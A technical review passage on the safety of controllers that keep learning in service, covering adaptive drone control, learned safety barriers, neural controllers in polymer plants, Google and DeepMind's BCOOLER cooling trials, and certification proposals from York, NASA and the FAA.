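| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's rule without the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Incremental dynamic inversion estimates the missing force directly from recent accelerations. Like L1, it has to filter that estimate, which adds lag. Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind tested, including steady winds up to twice as fast as any in its training data. The version trained on a much smaller drone (1.4 kilograms instead of 2.6) was nearly as accurate.

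Much of the advantage came from training on the ground. The controller in the fourth row uses the same learning rule, with a constant in place of the network's features, and it did about as well as incremental dynamic inversion. Adding the trained features cut the error by 22% in the strongest wind and by 43% in the varying wind. None of the six controllers combined the trained features with fixed coefficients, so the table does not show how much learning in flight added.

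The test also provides little information about the first seconds after a change. The averages leave out the initial adjustment because the drone flew a warm-up lap before the six measured laps. The varying wind partly makes up for this, but it rose and fell every 6.28 seconds, exactly the time of one lap. The drone therefore met the same wind at the same point of each lap, and features that depend on its motion could have accounted for some of the variation. A wind with a different period would be a stricter test.

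In a separate demonstration, the 85-centimetre-wide drone flew through gates 110 centimetres wide. In one of these runs the wind varied, again with the same period as the lap. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and a breeze of up to 17 km/h, the average error was 7.5 centimetres.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped to fund Neural-Fly. The agency's Learning Introspective Control programme similarly aims to let machines adjust their own control after events their designers did not foresee.

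### Frozen networks that adapt

A controller can also adjust to new conditions with every weight frozen. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, designers train two networks in simulation with many different loads, surfaces and motor strengths. The first network controls the legs, using the usual measurements and a short list of numbers that summarises the current conditions. A real robot cannot measure most of those conditions, so the second network estimates the list from the robot's recent movements and commands. When the robot steps onto a slippery surface, the estimates change and the first network adjusts the gait.

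The list serves the same purpose as Neural-Fly's coefficients, and whether an engineer calls such numbers weights or internal state is largely a choice of label. An engineer could rebuild the one-gain controller from earlier as a network with frozen weights that stores the gain k in its memory and updates it by the same learning rule. It would issue the same commands, and sensor noise would push it past the same stability limit. A ban on weight updates would forbid the original controller but allow the rebuilt one, although the plant would behave identically with either.

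Ordinary controllers do something similar, though engineers do not normally call it learning. The fixed-gain controller in the wind tunnel kept a running total of past errors, which let it adjust to the average wind within the first lap.

Safety depends on how long the network's memory lasts and how far that memory can move the command. If a network carries its memory from one step to the next, it can drift for hours unless something like a leak or a limit prevents it. A network that reads only the last half-second of data avoids this because each reading soon drops out of its input.

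Frozen networks are easier to test because their function stays fixed. But their output depends on a history of measurements, and there are far too many possible histories to test every one.

Outside its training conditions, an estimator like the one in Rapid Motor Adaptation may persist in a wrong estimate, because it does not compare predicted force with measured force in service. Neural-Fly makes this comparison, so it can detect and reduce an error even in a wind that was not in its training data.

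Some designers skip the estimate and train a single network, the neural version of a robust fixed controller, to work acceptably across many randomly chosen conditions. O'Connell and colleagues note that this favours average performance over precision in any particular condition.

### A learned model in a safety constraint

Neural-Fly reduces tracking errors but has no specific means of keeping the drone away from obstacles. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) combined learning in flight with a control barrier function, a constraint that keeps a machine inside a set of safe states. The computer changes the ordinary controller's command only as much as needed to satisfy the constraint. Unlike run-time assurance, this method does not hand control to a backup.

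Suppose a drone is z metres from a boundary that it must not cross, and its controller sets the acceleration u away from the boundary. The wind adds an unknown acceleration d. With the constants from Pan and colleagues' simulations, the constraint for this simplified case is

u + d + 6z′ + 9z ≥ 0

Far from the boundary, the term 9z is large and the drone can move freely. As z shrinks, so does the permitted closing speed. When the drone is half a metre from the boundary and closing at 1 metre per second, u + d must be at least 1.5 metres per second squared. If the wind pushes the drone towards the boundary at 2 metres per second squared, the controller must supply at least 3.5.

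The controller does not know d, so it uses a learned estimate and subtracts a margin D to allow for estimation error. With an estimate of −1.8 and a margin of 0.5, it supplies 1.5 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 3.8, which is enough. With an estimate of −0.5 and the same margin, it supplies only 2.5, which violates the constraint. A margin of 3 would be safe even with an estimate of zero, but it would keep the drone needlessly far from the boundary in calm air.

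The estimate comes from a neural network that learns the difference between the motion predicted by a simple model of the drone and the measured motion. To let all the network's weights change during flight, Pan and colleagues separated learning from control. The computer solves for a safe command about 100 times a second, updates the margin 10 times a second and finishes a new network about twice a second. The estimate blends the three most recent networks, so that a new one does not take over all at once.

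The margin comes from a method called conformal prediction. After each new network takes over, the computer collects prediction errors on fresh data, giving more weight to recent ones. It then sets D so that a chosen share of the errors, 90% in the flights, falls below it.

The 90% guarantee applies to the estimate at a given moment, not to a whole flight, so it does not mean that nine flights in ten will be safe. If the errors at successive updates were independent, the chance of staying within the margin for ten updates in a row would be about 35%. Real errors are not independent, however, and exceeding the margin does not always lead to a violation.

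The version that flew also differs from the one in the theorem. It approximated the disturbance from the differences between successive readings, because the true disturbance is not directly measurable. Pan and colleagues prove a bound that avoids this approximation, provided the designer knows how quickly the disturbance and the trajectory can change.

In a simulation with a varying disturbance and a single obstacle, the extra caution from the proven bound outweighed the benefit of learning. The robot stayed an average of 2.62 metres from the obstacle with the proven bound, compared with 1.59 metres with a barrier that had no learned model and 0.36 metres with the approximate bound.

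None of the neural versions violated the constraint in the simulations. Under the same varying disturbance, an older adaptive barrier violated it 42.5% of the time, even after extensive tuning.

### Violations in the physical trials

In the physical tests, a 38-gram drone flew a figure of eight for 150 seconds while three box fans blew air at 7.6 metres per second. It had to stay at least 1 metre horizontally from the centres of two obstacles. Cameras tracked its position, and a laptop did the calculations and sent commands by radio. The results are averages over five trials.

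| Controller | Time in violation | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive barrier, disturbance depends on position | 53.14% | 0.06 m |
| Adaptive barrier, constant disturbance | 53.01% | 0.06 m |
| Neural barrier, learning starts after 500 readings | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural barrier, learning starts after 2,400 readings | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
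| Neural barrier trained beforehand, first stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural barrier trained beforehand, second stage | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The barrier without a learned model allows for the largest disturbance estimated from recent data, wherever the drone is. It was the safest in the wind and the most conservative. With the neural barriers, the drone flew closer to the obstacles but spent more time over the limit. The neural barriers were far better than the two adaptive barriers, which assume a simple form for the disturbance. The trials did not include the neural network without its error margin, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the better model.

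Pan and colleagues trained their network in two stages. The first used 150 seconds of flight under the barrier without a learned model, and the second added 150 seconds flown with the first-stage network. The extra training brought the drone closer to the obstacles on average, but it more than tripled the time in violation. These measurements contradict the paper's statement that the barrier trained beforehand preserved safety throughout.

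The two versions that learned only in flight show the effect of a warm start. One began training after about 4 seconds of data, collected at 120 readings a second, and the other after 20 seconds. Waiting longer made the early flight visibly steadier and cut the time in violation from about 2.1 seconds per flight to 0.6. It also reduced the average deepest intrusion from about 12 centimetres, which was worse than with either adaptive barrier, to less than 1 centimetre.

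Four seconds of data cover only about a sixth of one figure of eight, so a network trained on them has to extrapolate to the rest. The margin is meant to cover the resulting errors, but it too depends on recent data. In the simulations, the margin covered the true disturbance less often than intended until about 10 seconds of data had accumulated, the same period in which the model was least accurate.

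Waiting 20 seconds is reasonable for a drone that takes off in a known wind with a cautious barrier protecting it meanwhile, but it might be far too long after sudden damage. Even with the later start, the prediction closely matched the measured disturbance only from about 35 seconds into the flight. The fans blew steadily in all these trials, although the wind on the drone changed as it moved in and out of the airstream.

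### Learning that changes its own data

A controller that learns in service also affects what it can learn next, because its commands determine which states the plant visits. Galatolo and Lippi study this by simulating their noisy oscillator. A conventional controller pulls the state x towards zero, and a learned correction is meant to cancel a force of 0.15x³.

In one experiment, the correction was learning while a strong conventional controller pulled x back toward zero faster than the reference model required. The excess counted as an error, so the correction began to cancel it by pushing x outward. When the researchers switched to a gentler conventional controller, the outward push remained. Near zero, each step multiplied x by about 1.26 instead of the intended 0.8, and x settled around −1.4 or +1.4 rather than at zero.

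Training under the same conventional controller as in service prevented this. Training for longer would not have done so, because even a perfectly trained correction would have multiplied x by 1.35. When learning continued after the switch in the simulation, the state eventually returned to the centre, but a real machine might not survive the excursion.

Neural-Fly is less prone to this error. Its training data also came from flights under a different controller, but its network learns the force of the wind, which does not include the force commanded by that controller.

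A learning rate that is too high can be hard to detect from the plant's output. In the simulated oscillator, stability ended at a learning rate of about 2.0. Between 2.0 and 2.19, a record of the weights would have shown one weight changing sign at every step, but the resulting swings in x were about the size of the ordinary noise. Above 2.19, x swung across its whole permitted range.

Good regulation, by contrast, slows learning because it keeps x small. The rule can learn the coefficient of x³ only from data in which x³ is large enough to matter. The information in the data depends on the average of x⁶, the square of x³, so it falls with the sixth power of the typical size of x. When Galatolo and Lippi reduced the noise from 0.18 to 0.10, the slowest part of the learning took about 34 times as long, some 78,000 steps instead of 2,300. After 40,000 steps, the learned coefficient was only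 0.054, about a third of the correct value.

The plant ran well throughout because the missing part of the correction hardly matters when x is near zero. It would matter if a large push moved x into a range where the correction was still wrong. These simulations averaged each update over as many as 100,000 copies of the plant, so updates on a single machine would be much noisier.

A drone hovering in a steady wind provides similarly little information, because Neural-Fly's features barely change. The leak gradually erases what the rule learned earlier but the current data no longer determine. If the drone then manoeuvres sharply, the rule must relearn it during the manoeuvre.

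## Learning controllers in process plants and building cooling

A polymer plant changes its operating regime on purpose, to make several grades of plastic in the same reactor. The grades differ in properties such as the melt flow index, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows. To change grade, operators adjust the temperature and the flows of hydrogen, catalyst and other ingredients while the reactor keeps running.

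*Evolution of an Industrial Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller* explains that conventional controllers often need separate tuning for each operating condition. In plants that make several grades of plastic, planners try to schedule the grades so that each specification overlaps with the next. When this is not possible, the plant makes off-grade plastic during the change. A neural network that models the reactor across all its grades could avoid much of the retuning.

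Paul Turner of AspenTech, which sells process control software, thought this dangerous. He considered grade changes the most safety-critical procedures in a plant apart from start-up and shutdown, and objected to any use of neural networks in moving process valves. *An Essential Evolution in Nonliner Polymer Production Control*, by staff of AspenTech and the plastics maker SABIC, adds that guaranteeing the safety of an accurate network on a running plant would cost too much.

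### A good fit with the wrong gain

Turner's main objection concerns the process gain, which is how much a product property changes for each unit of valve movement (b in the shower example). A model-based controller divides the desired change in the property by the model's gain to work out how far to move the valve. But training usually minimises only the error in the predicted property, so a network can fit its data well and still have the wrong gain. In a 2008 patent, *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-Linear Approximator*, Turner, Guiver and colleagues warn that between two regions of data "any result could occur".

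Suppose the melt flow index y depends on the hydrogen flow u as y = 6 + 2u, so the true process gain is 2. The plant has made two grades. A flow of 2 gave an index of 10, and a flow of 4 gave 14. Many curves pass through these two points, including

y = 6 + 2u + 4(u − 2)(u − 3)(u − 4)

This curve fits both grades exactly and gives the right index, 12, at a flow of 3, halfway between them. But its slope there is −2 instead of +2.

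Suppose that during a grade change the flow is 3, the index is 12 and the target is 13. The controller tries to remove half the error at each step:

change in flow = 0.5 × error / model gain

If it keeps using the gain that the model gives at a flow of 3, the results are as follows.

| Step | Error with a gain of +2 | Error with a gain of −2 | Hydrogen flow with a gain of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
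| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

As with the shower's swapped pipes, every correction increases the error. The fifth step shuts the hydrogen valve completely.

A gain that is too small can do as much damage in one step. At a flow of 2.58, the slope of the same curve is only 0.117, so an error of 1 would make the controller raise the flow by 4.3 units. The index would then rise by about 8.6 instead of 0.5.

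The curve in this example is an unusually bad fit, and real training would often produce a smoother one, but a low prediction error does not rule out such a curve. In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, Turner and Guiver plot the gain of a network trained on real plant data and checked on separate test data. The gain followed the distribution of the data and fell to zero in places, which no engineer would accept as a description of the plant.

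In plants with several valves, the controller may also need to make very large moves when the valves have nearly the same effects. Suppose two valves each raise two properties, and the model gives every gain as 1 except one, which is 1.01. To raise the second property by 1 unit without changing the first, the controller would have to move one valve by +100 units and the other by −100. Turner and Guiver point out that limits on the individual gains would not prevent this, because each gain looks reasonable by itself.

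### Networks with bounded derivatives

As a remedy, Turner and Guiver propose building limits on the gain into the network. In many ordinary networks, each unit applies tanh(x), which levels off at both ends. Its slope is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.01 at x = 3, so the model's gain may approach zero far from the training data.

A bounded-derivative network uses the integral of this function, log(cosh(x)), plus a straight line. One example in the paper is

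y = log(cosh(x)) + 1.1x

with the slope tanh(x) + 1.1. Since tanh(x) always lies between −1 and 1, the slope always lies between 0.1 and 2.1. It cannot reach zero or change sign, and far from the data the curve becomes a straight line.

With more units, the gain is a constant plus a weighted sum of tanh terms. If the constant is 1.1 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the gain again lies between 0.1 and 2.1. During training, the program accepts only weights that keep these limits within the range the engineer chose. An earlier method by Eric Hartman also constrained the gain during training, but Turner and Guiver object that it checked only a small sample of the possible inputs.

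This solves the sign problem if the engineer knows the correct sign and it never changes, but it does not ensure that the size is right. The shower controller that sets K from an estimate of b becomes unstable once the true b is more than four times the estimate, and limits of 0.1 and 2.1 allow errors much larger than that. In *Introducing the bounded derivative network*, Turner and Guiver concede that extrapolation is not usually an advantage unless engineers fully understand the process.

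They also had a commercial interest, since both worked for AspenTech, which owned the patent and used the network at the core of its product Aspen Apollo. They describe this product as the world's only truly universal controller of its kind and cite more than 30 polymer applications. Their evidence from a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, consists of simulated grade changes and praise from an IT manager at SABIC, which ran the plant. They report no test of an ordinary neural controller on the same plant.

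Once the limits are in force, the network is not a universal approximator, meaning one that can represent any ordinary function as closely as desired, because a network whose output can only slope upwards cannot represent a curve that falls. The patent is correct on this point, although the paper calls the network a universal approximator.

None of this makes the mathematics wrong, and anyone can check the bounds. Later industrial experience also shows that controllers based on nonlinear models can run polymer plants for long periods. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* describes one in continuous use since October 2012. The system ran on AspenTech software, which the company had to extend for the purpose, and linked two controllers because temperature settled much faster than polymer quality.

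### Fixed networks and networks that keep learning

Most of Turner and Guiver's ten objections apply to any fitted network, even one with frozen weights. These objections include zero gains, reversed gains, poor extrapolation and the need for large amounts of training data.

Turner and Guiver also object that engineers surround plant networks with limits and backup models, which they treat as proof that the technology is unsuitable. They compare it to a driver whom nobody would trust without such protection. This objection is less convincing, since the limits may be what makes a useful but imperfect controller acceptable, and NASA relied on them for its F-15.

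Only one of the ten objections deals directly with changes after installation. As the process drifts away from the training data, engineers have to retrain the network offline, after either waiting months for new data or running expensive plant tests.

Learning in service would add a problem that is not on the list. A plant that makes one grade for weeks provides data from almost a single operating point. While learning from that data, a network could lose the right gains between grades, just as the flight network lost its accuracy for slow flight while learning in fast flight. Nobody would notice the loss until the next grade change.

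In the hydrogen example, the first step lowers the index by 0.5, whereas the model predicted a rise of 0.5. Learning could also help here, because a controller that learned from this error could correct the sign before the valve closed. Bounded derivatives would prevent the wrong sign, provided the program enforced the limits at every update. The patent's flow chart includes a step for constrained adaptation of this kind while the plant runs.

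*Neural Network Self-Tuning Control Of Hot-Spot Temperature In A Fixed-Bed Catalytic Reactor* (Mazana and Nzama, 1997) proposes a controller that keeps learning while it runs a reactor that converts sulphur dioxide to sulphur trioxide. The reaction releases heat and creates a hot spot in the catalyst. The hot spot behaves differently as the catalyst's activity changes, so fixed controller settings become unsuitable.

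A network with four hidden units models the reactor from measurements taken every 30 seconds. Sums of products of its weights give estimates of the reactor's characteristics, including its process gain. These estimates set the three gains of a PID controller, which is a PI controller that also responds to the error's rate of change. The algorithm keeps updating the weights, so the PID gains change too.

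The published equations allow the estimated process gain to approach zero or change sign. In the reported results, control was smooth with cautious settings, but the control signal oscillated with aggressive ones. The network was trained on real plant data, but the paper does not make clear whether the controller then ran the reactor or a simulation of it. The paper is therefore better evidence that engineers wanted such a controller than that one worked safely in a plant.

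### Google's data centres

Google and its subsidiary DeepMind began with an advisory system, like the networks in the 2001 HSE review. From 2016 it recommended cooling settings, and data centre staff decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. The staff found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out by hand, so Google let the system control the cooling directly.

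*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes. Deep networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded combinations whose predicted effects were too uncertain, then chose the most efficient one that met the safety limits set by the operators. A local controller at the data centre checked the chosen settings against its own separate limits before applying them.

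If Google's system broke a limit, control passed to a neutral state. Operators could also switch back to the ordinary rules at any time, with a smooth handover. Google restricted the system to a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

The improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data, which implies that Google kept retraining the networks, but they do not say how often. They compare the results with past performance rather than with an ordinary controller running at the same time, so other changes at the data centres may account for part of the gain.

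### Two buildings and daily retraining

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial that used a better comparison, and gives the retraining schedule. DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems, carried out the experiments. Their controller, BCOOLER, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to prefer from the results of its earlier ones. It ran the cooling plant at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

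Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, and conventional controllers carried them out. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. The system retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far, so their weights changed in service, but only once a day.

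For each decision, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules. It then rejected any combination for which

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions > limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. An average prediction of 44.5°F passes if the spread is 0.3 but fails if the spread is 0.8. The controller therefore has fewer actions to choose from when the networks disagree about a new condition. This protection fails if all ten networks make the same mistake.

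From the remaining combinations, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explored by choosing at random, with a preference for actions that looked efficient but uncertain. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments a day. These experiments had to pass the same safety filter and gave the networks information that normal operation would not have provided.

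The ordinary rule-based controller took over if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable action. Staff at either company could also disengage BCOOLER. After that, Trane had to switch it back on by hand. Some of these handovers led the team to discover faulty sensor data.

The experiments lasted three months at each site, with BCOOLER and the ordinary controller running on alternate days. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and cooling demand, Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the ordinary controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. It stayed within the limits about as often.

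Alternating the controllers makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance. However, the team excluded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. The savings were therefore measured in settled operation, and little can be inferred from them about transients. The team also could not compare daily retraining with fixed weights. Savings grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues suggest learning, software fixes and cooler weather as possible reasons.

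### A zero gain in practice

Early versions of BCOOLER had one of the faults that Turner and Guiver describe, a model gain close to zero. When the engineers changed the settings fed into a model, its energy prediction often did not change.

The training data caused the fault. The ordinary controller had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict energy use accurately from the weather and the cooling demand alone. Its prediction error was low even though it had not learned the effect of each setting, which is necessary for choosing between them.

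To detect the problem, the team compiled a few dozen relationships that experts knew to be true. For example, running two chillers (the machines that cool the water) when demand is low uses more energy than running one. For each relationship, the team changed one setting in the model and checked whether the prediction changed as expected. The combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model, though the paper does not say whether each day's retrained networks had to pass this test.

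The engineers also reduced the number of inputs and trained only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control. They left out about ten times as much data from the ordinary controller because those data varied too little. Some changes made the overall predictions less accurate but the gains more realistic, which was better for control.

A fixed rule, rather than the learned model, set the number of chillers in use. To avoid wear, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, a limit similar to a dwell time. The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, and predicting two hours ahead was too difficult. In cold weather, the plants could also switch to free cooling, which uses outside air to cool the water without the chillers' compressors. BCOOLER always chose settings for both modes, and the plant ignored those that did not apply.

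Adapting to faulty sensors also created a risk. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F too high compared with the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned that it could save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F and still stay within the limit. But if a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting could produce water at 47°F. After a month of operation, a new day's readings make up only a few per cent of the training data, so the networks might take some time to correct the error.

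### Industrial uses in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses the BCOOLER trials as its example of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting deployment. It excludes Google's data centres because it requires a public primary source showing that they used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. For safety, how the networks change and what checks their decisions matter more than whether the method is called reinforcement learning.

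Public descriptions of current products often leave out how the networks change. AspenTech sells a nonlinear controller for polymer plants that automates grade changes, start-ups and shutdowns. Its product page describes models that engineers develop for different catalysts and combine into one controller. This suggests that the networks change between versions, but does not rule out learning in service.

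Imubit, another supplier, lets operators change the controller's limits on plant conditions and on how far it may move a setting, within ranges that engineers set. These safeguards are useful with or without learning, but the company does not say in its description whether the weights change in service.

Many industrial neural networks do not control anything directly. The *Q2 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, describes networks that estimate product quality from temperatures, pressures and other readings, replacing slow laboratory tests. It cites their ability to "continuously improve" as an advantage but gives no retraining schedule. A conventional controller can use such an estimate to move a valve, so a bad update to the network could still affect the plant.

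Of the documented cases, BCOOLER has the clearest update schedule, with its weights changing daily during a trial that ended years ago. Commercial secrecy makes it hard to tell how many plants now use controllers updated this way.

### Time to intervene

In the hydrogen example, the error grew fivefold in four steps. Four steps would take 20 minutes at BCOOLER's five-minute interval, long enough for an operator to notice and switch to the ordinary controller. They would take two minutes at the sulphur dioxide reactor's 30-second interval. The X-15 broke up 4 minutes and 47 seconds after its release from the B-52, which is less than one BCOOLER interval.

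The slow plant also has a better backup, because the ordinary controller that ran the buildings before BCOOLER took over still suited them, unlike the conventional controller of a damaged aircraft. Mistakes also do less harm in a building. A poor experimental setting may waste some electricity or make a room too warm for a while, whereas 14 experiments a day would be too dangerous in an aircraft near the stall.

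Extra time helps only if somebody notices the problem and knows what to do. Chambers and colleagues list over-reliance and a loss of skill among workers among the risks of industrial AI. An operator who has not run a grade change by hand for years may struggle to take over halfway through one. Operators also have less time to respond in a polymer plant than in a cooling system if the reaction releases heat quickly. During a grade change, the model may also be working in conditions that fall between those covered by its data.

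## Proposals for validating a controller that changes

Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes the evidence used to approve a conventional flight controller. Engineers show that the controller is stable on a model of the aircraft. They add gain and phase margins to cover differences between the real aircraft and the model, such as weight, dents and dirt. They check that the software computes exactly the function they analysed, and flight tests confirm the result. All of this evidence concerns one fixed function, but learning in service changes the function, so the safety argument for a controller that learns must be about something else that stays fixed.

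### What can stay fixed

One proposal is to validate every controller that the learning rule can reach. For example, the one-gain controller with a measurement delay of 0.1 seconds is stable for any constant gain between 1 and about 15.1. If weight limits keep the gain k between 2 and 12, every controller within reach is stable, whatever data the learning rule receives.

This argument covers only constant gains. A system can still diverge when it switches between gains that would each stabilise it if held constant, so the designer also has to limit how fast k changes. The argument also covers only the plant that the designer analysed. If damage raises the plant's constant a from 1 to 3, a gain of 2 no longer stabilises it. The check also becomes very large when there are many weights. For the F-15's 23 weights, testing just the two extreme values of each would take about 8.4 million combinations.

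Another option is to validate the learning process, as the Lyapunov proof for the one-gain rule does. The proof holds for every value of *a* and every starting gain, so it would still apply after the damage, but it assumes that measurements arrive without delay or noise.

The third proposal is to guard the controller with a monitor, which could replace the learned gain with a fixed gain of 5 whenever x leaves a safe range. The engineers then don't need to prove anything about the learning, but they must show that a gain of 5 still works on the plant as it is when the monitor makes the switch.

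### The York criteria and the constrained network

The York group chose to limit what the network can learn. Kurd and Kelly began with criteria for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The network must meet four conditions:

- Its outputs match the wanted function, or at least a part of that function that engineers have shown to be safe.
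- Its observable behaviour stays predictable and repeatable while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

The repeatability condition matters most for learning in service. It applies to outputs, so the weights may change as long as no safe output becomes unsafe. Kurd and Kelly's strict version rules out any forgetting of learned examples as the network adapts. The two-feature flight network described earlier would fail, because learning in fast flight changed its output in slow flight. But the condition suits wear better than damage, because an output that was safe before an aircraft lost half its tail may be dangerous afterwards.

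Kurd and Kelly do not accept good test results alone as evidence for these conditions. They want engineers to be able to break the learned function into parts and examine each one for hazards. This is almost impossible in an ordinary network because all the weights contribute to every task.

The group therefore chose a network made of readable rules. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a rule can apply partly, so the output blends several rules. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2004) applied safety constraints to such a network in *Exploiting Safety Constraints in Fuzzy Self-organising Maps for Safety Critical Applications*. Kurd and Kelly (2007) give the full account in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* and call the result a Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN).

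Limits on the rules also limit the whole function, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two rules set the angle of an engine's inlet guide vanes, which direct air into the compressor. One applies fully at 60% engine speed and the other at 90%, and between those speeds the output is a proportional blend of the two. The engineers let the angle vary between 10 and 14 degrees in the first rule and between 30 and 36 degrees in the second.

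At 75% speed both rules count equally, so the output always lies between 20 and 25 degrees. The slope lies between 0.53 and 0.87 degrees per percentage point of speed. Whatever the network learns, its output cannot jump or respond in the wrong direction. This gives the same kind of protection as the bounded derivatives that AspenTech used in polymer plants.

The York lifecycle fits hazard analysis around two periods of learning. Experts first write down the rules they know, and engineers check them for hazards before building them into the network. During development, the network may adjust these rules and add new ones. Between rounds of training, the engineers extract the rules and examine them again. Before the network enters service, they work out how far each rule may safely change. In service, the structure stays fixed and the network can only adjust its rules within those limits. Fixing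 the structure also prevents the network from growing until it runs out of memory or takes too long to respond.

### The engine study and its limits

In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied the constrained network and the lifecycle to a jet engine. The network was meant to adapt as the engine wore, at a lower cost than conventional methods. Their results, from a simulation tool and an engine model, demonstrate that a network with these limits can control the model while learning. Kurd and Kelly argue, but do not demonstrate, that the limits would satisfy a certification authority and that the hazard analysis found all the limits that matter.

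The group later described serious difficulties with its own approach in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, 2009). The limits stay fixed during learning, so an unexpected failure can invalidate them at once. Engineers also find it impractical to work out such limits for a controller with several inputs. If each of four inputs has five fuzzy ranges, the network may need 625 rules, each with its own limits. Engineers also cannot analyse one adaptive controller without considering the others on the same engine.

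One set of limits may not be enough for the engine, because limits designed for normal flight could prevent a manoeuvre that would save the aircraft. The engine's main hazard is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy it. In normal operation, the controllers' targets are a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813°C. To avoid a collision, the pilot may need all the available thrust, and the paper's acceptable values then become a surge margin of 1% and a blade temperature of 1,730°C.

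Kurd and colleagues propose calculating new limits during flight. A computer would rank the current risks, search for new rules for all the controllers together and test each candidate on a detailed engine model. The search would start from a library of situations that engineers prepared in advance. The proposal therefore covers unexpected but foreseeable failures, such as overheated turbine blades, and is less useful for failures that nobody has imagined.

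It also makes safety depend on the accuracy of the engine model. Because even small changes in the engine can make the model inaccurate, the paper suggests using machine learning to keep the model up to date. The program that checks the adaptive controllers would then also learn in service, so it would need validating too. The framework is a concept, and the paper leaves its safety assurance to future work.

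### What NASA and the FAA found missing

NASA researchers assessed adaptive controllers against the existing approval process for aircraft software. According to Burken and Larson, the F-15 flights were partly meant to provide experience for developing ways to verify flight-critical neural networks. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil airspace. He excluded gain scheduling, which engineers can test one setting at a time.

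Jacklin went through 25 topics in DO-178B, the software guidance that the FAA used, and judged that adaptive control made six of them harder:

- performance requirements
- software requirements
- the verification plan
- test cases and procedures
- the certification plan
- records from the software's life cycle

Most of the other tasks, such as managing versions and providing source code, are no harder than for ordinary software.

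The first difficulty is writing requirements that an engineer can test. "Recover from damage" is too vague. A testable requirement might be that, after the tail loses half its effect, the aircraft must follow its reference model to within 10% after three seconds, without exceeding 2 g, and must still tolerate an extra delay of 0.1 seconds. But this covers only one failure, and the controller was meant to learn in service so that it could cope with failures nobody had listed.

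Some developers told Jacklin that they could satisfy every item in DO-178B with existing methods. He agrees that they could write the documents, but objects that nobody has a way to measure whether the contents are adequate, and that there is no earlier approval to compare them with. He calls for better simulation, methods for determining whether and how fast learning converges, measures of performance in abnormal flight, formal proofs about the software, in-flight monitoring, and a worked-out safety case. Ten years later, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) still treated certification gaps as a separate topic.

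The FAA sponsored a broader study by NASA's Langley Research Center and Honeywell. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) trace the problem to the assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. They conclude that determining how the software guidance applies is extremely difficult for adaptive systems in general, but possible for a particular system. The Honeywell team worked out how adaptation in one example controller affects each objective in DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B.

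Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend considering the whole aircraft system before the software. This is sensible, because a program can execute a learning rule correctly and still drive a gain past its stability limit. Their report is a preliminary examination and does not represent FAA policy.

### A confidence measure for the network's output

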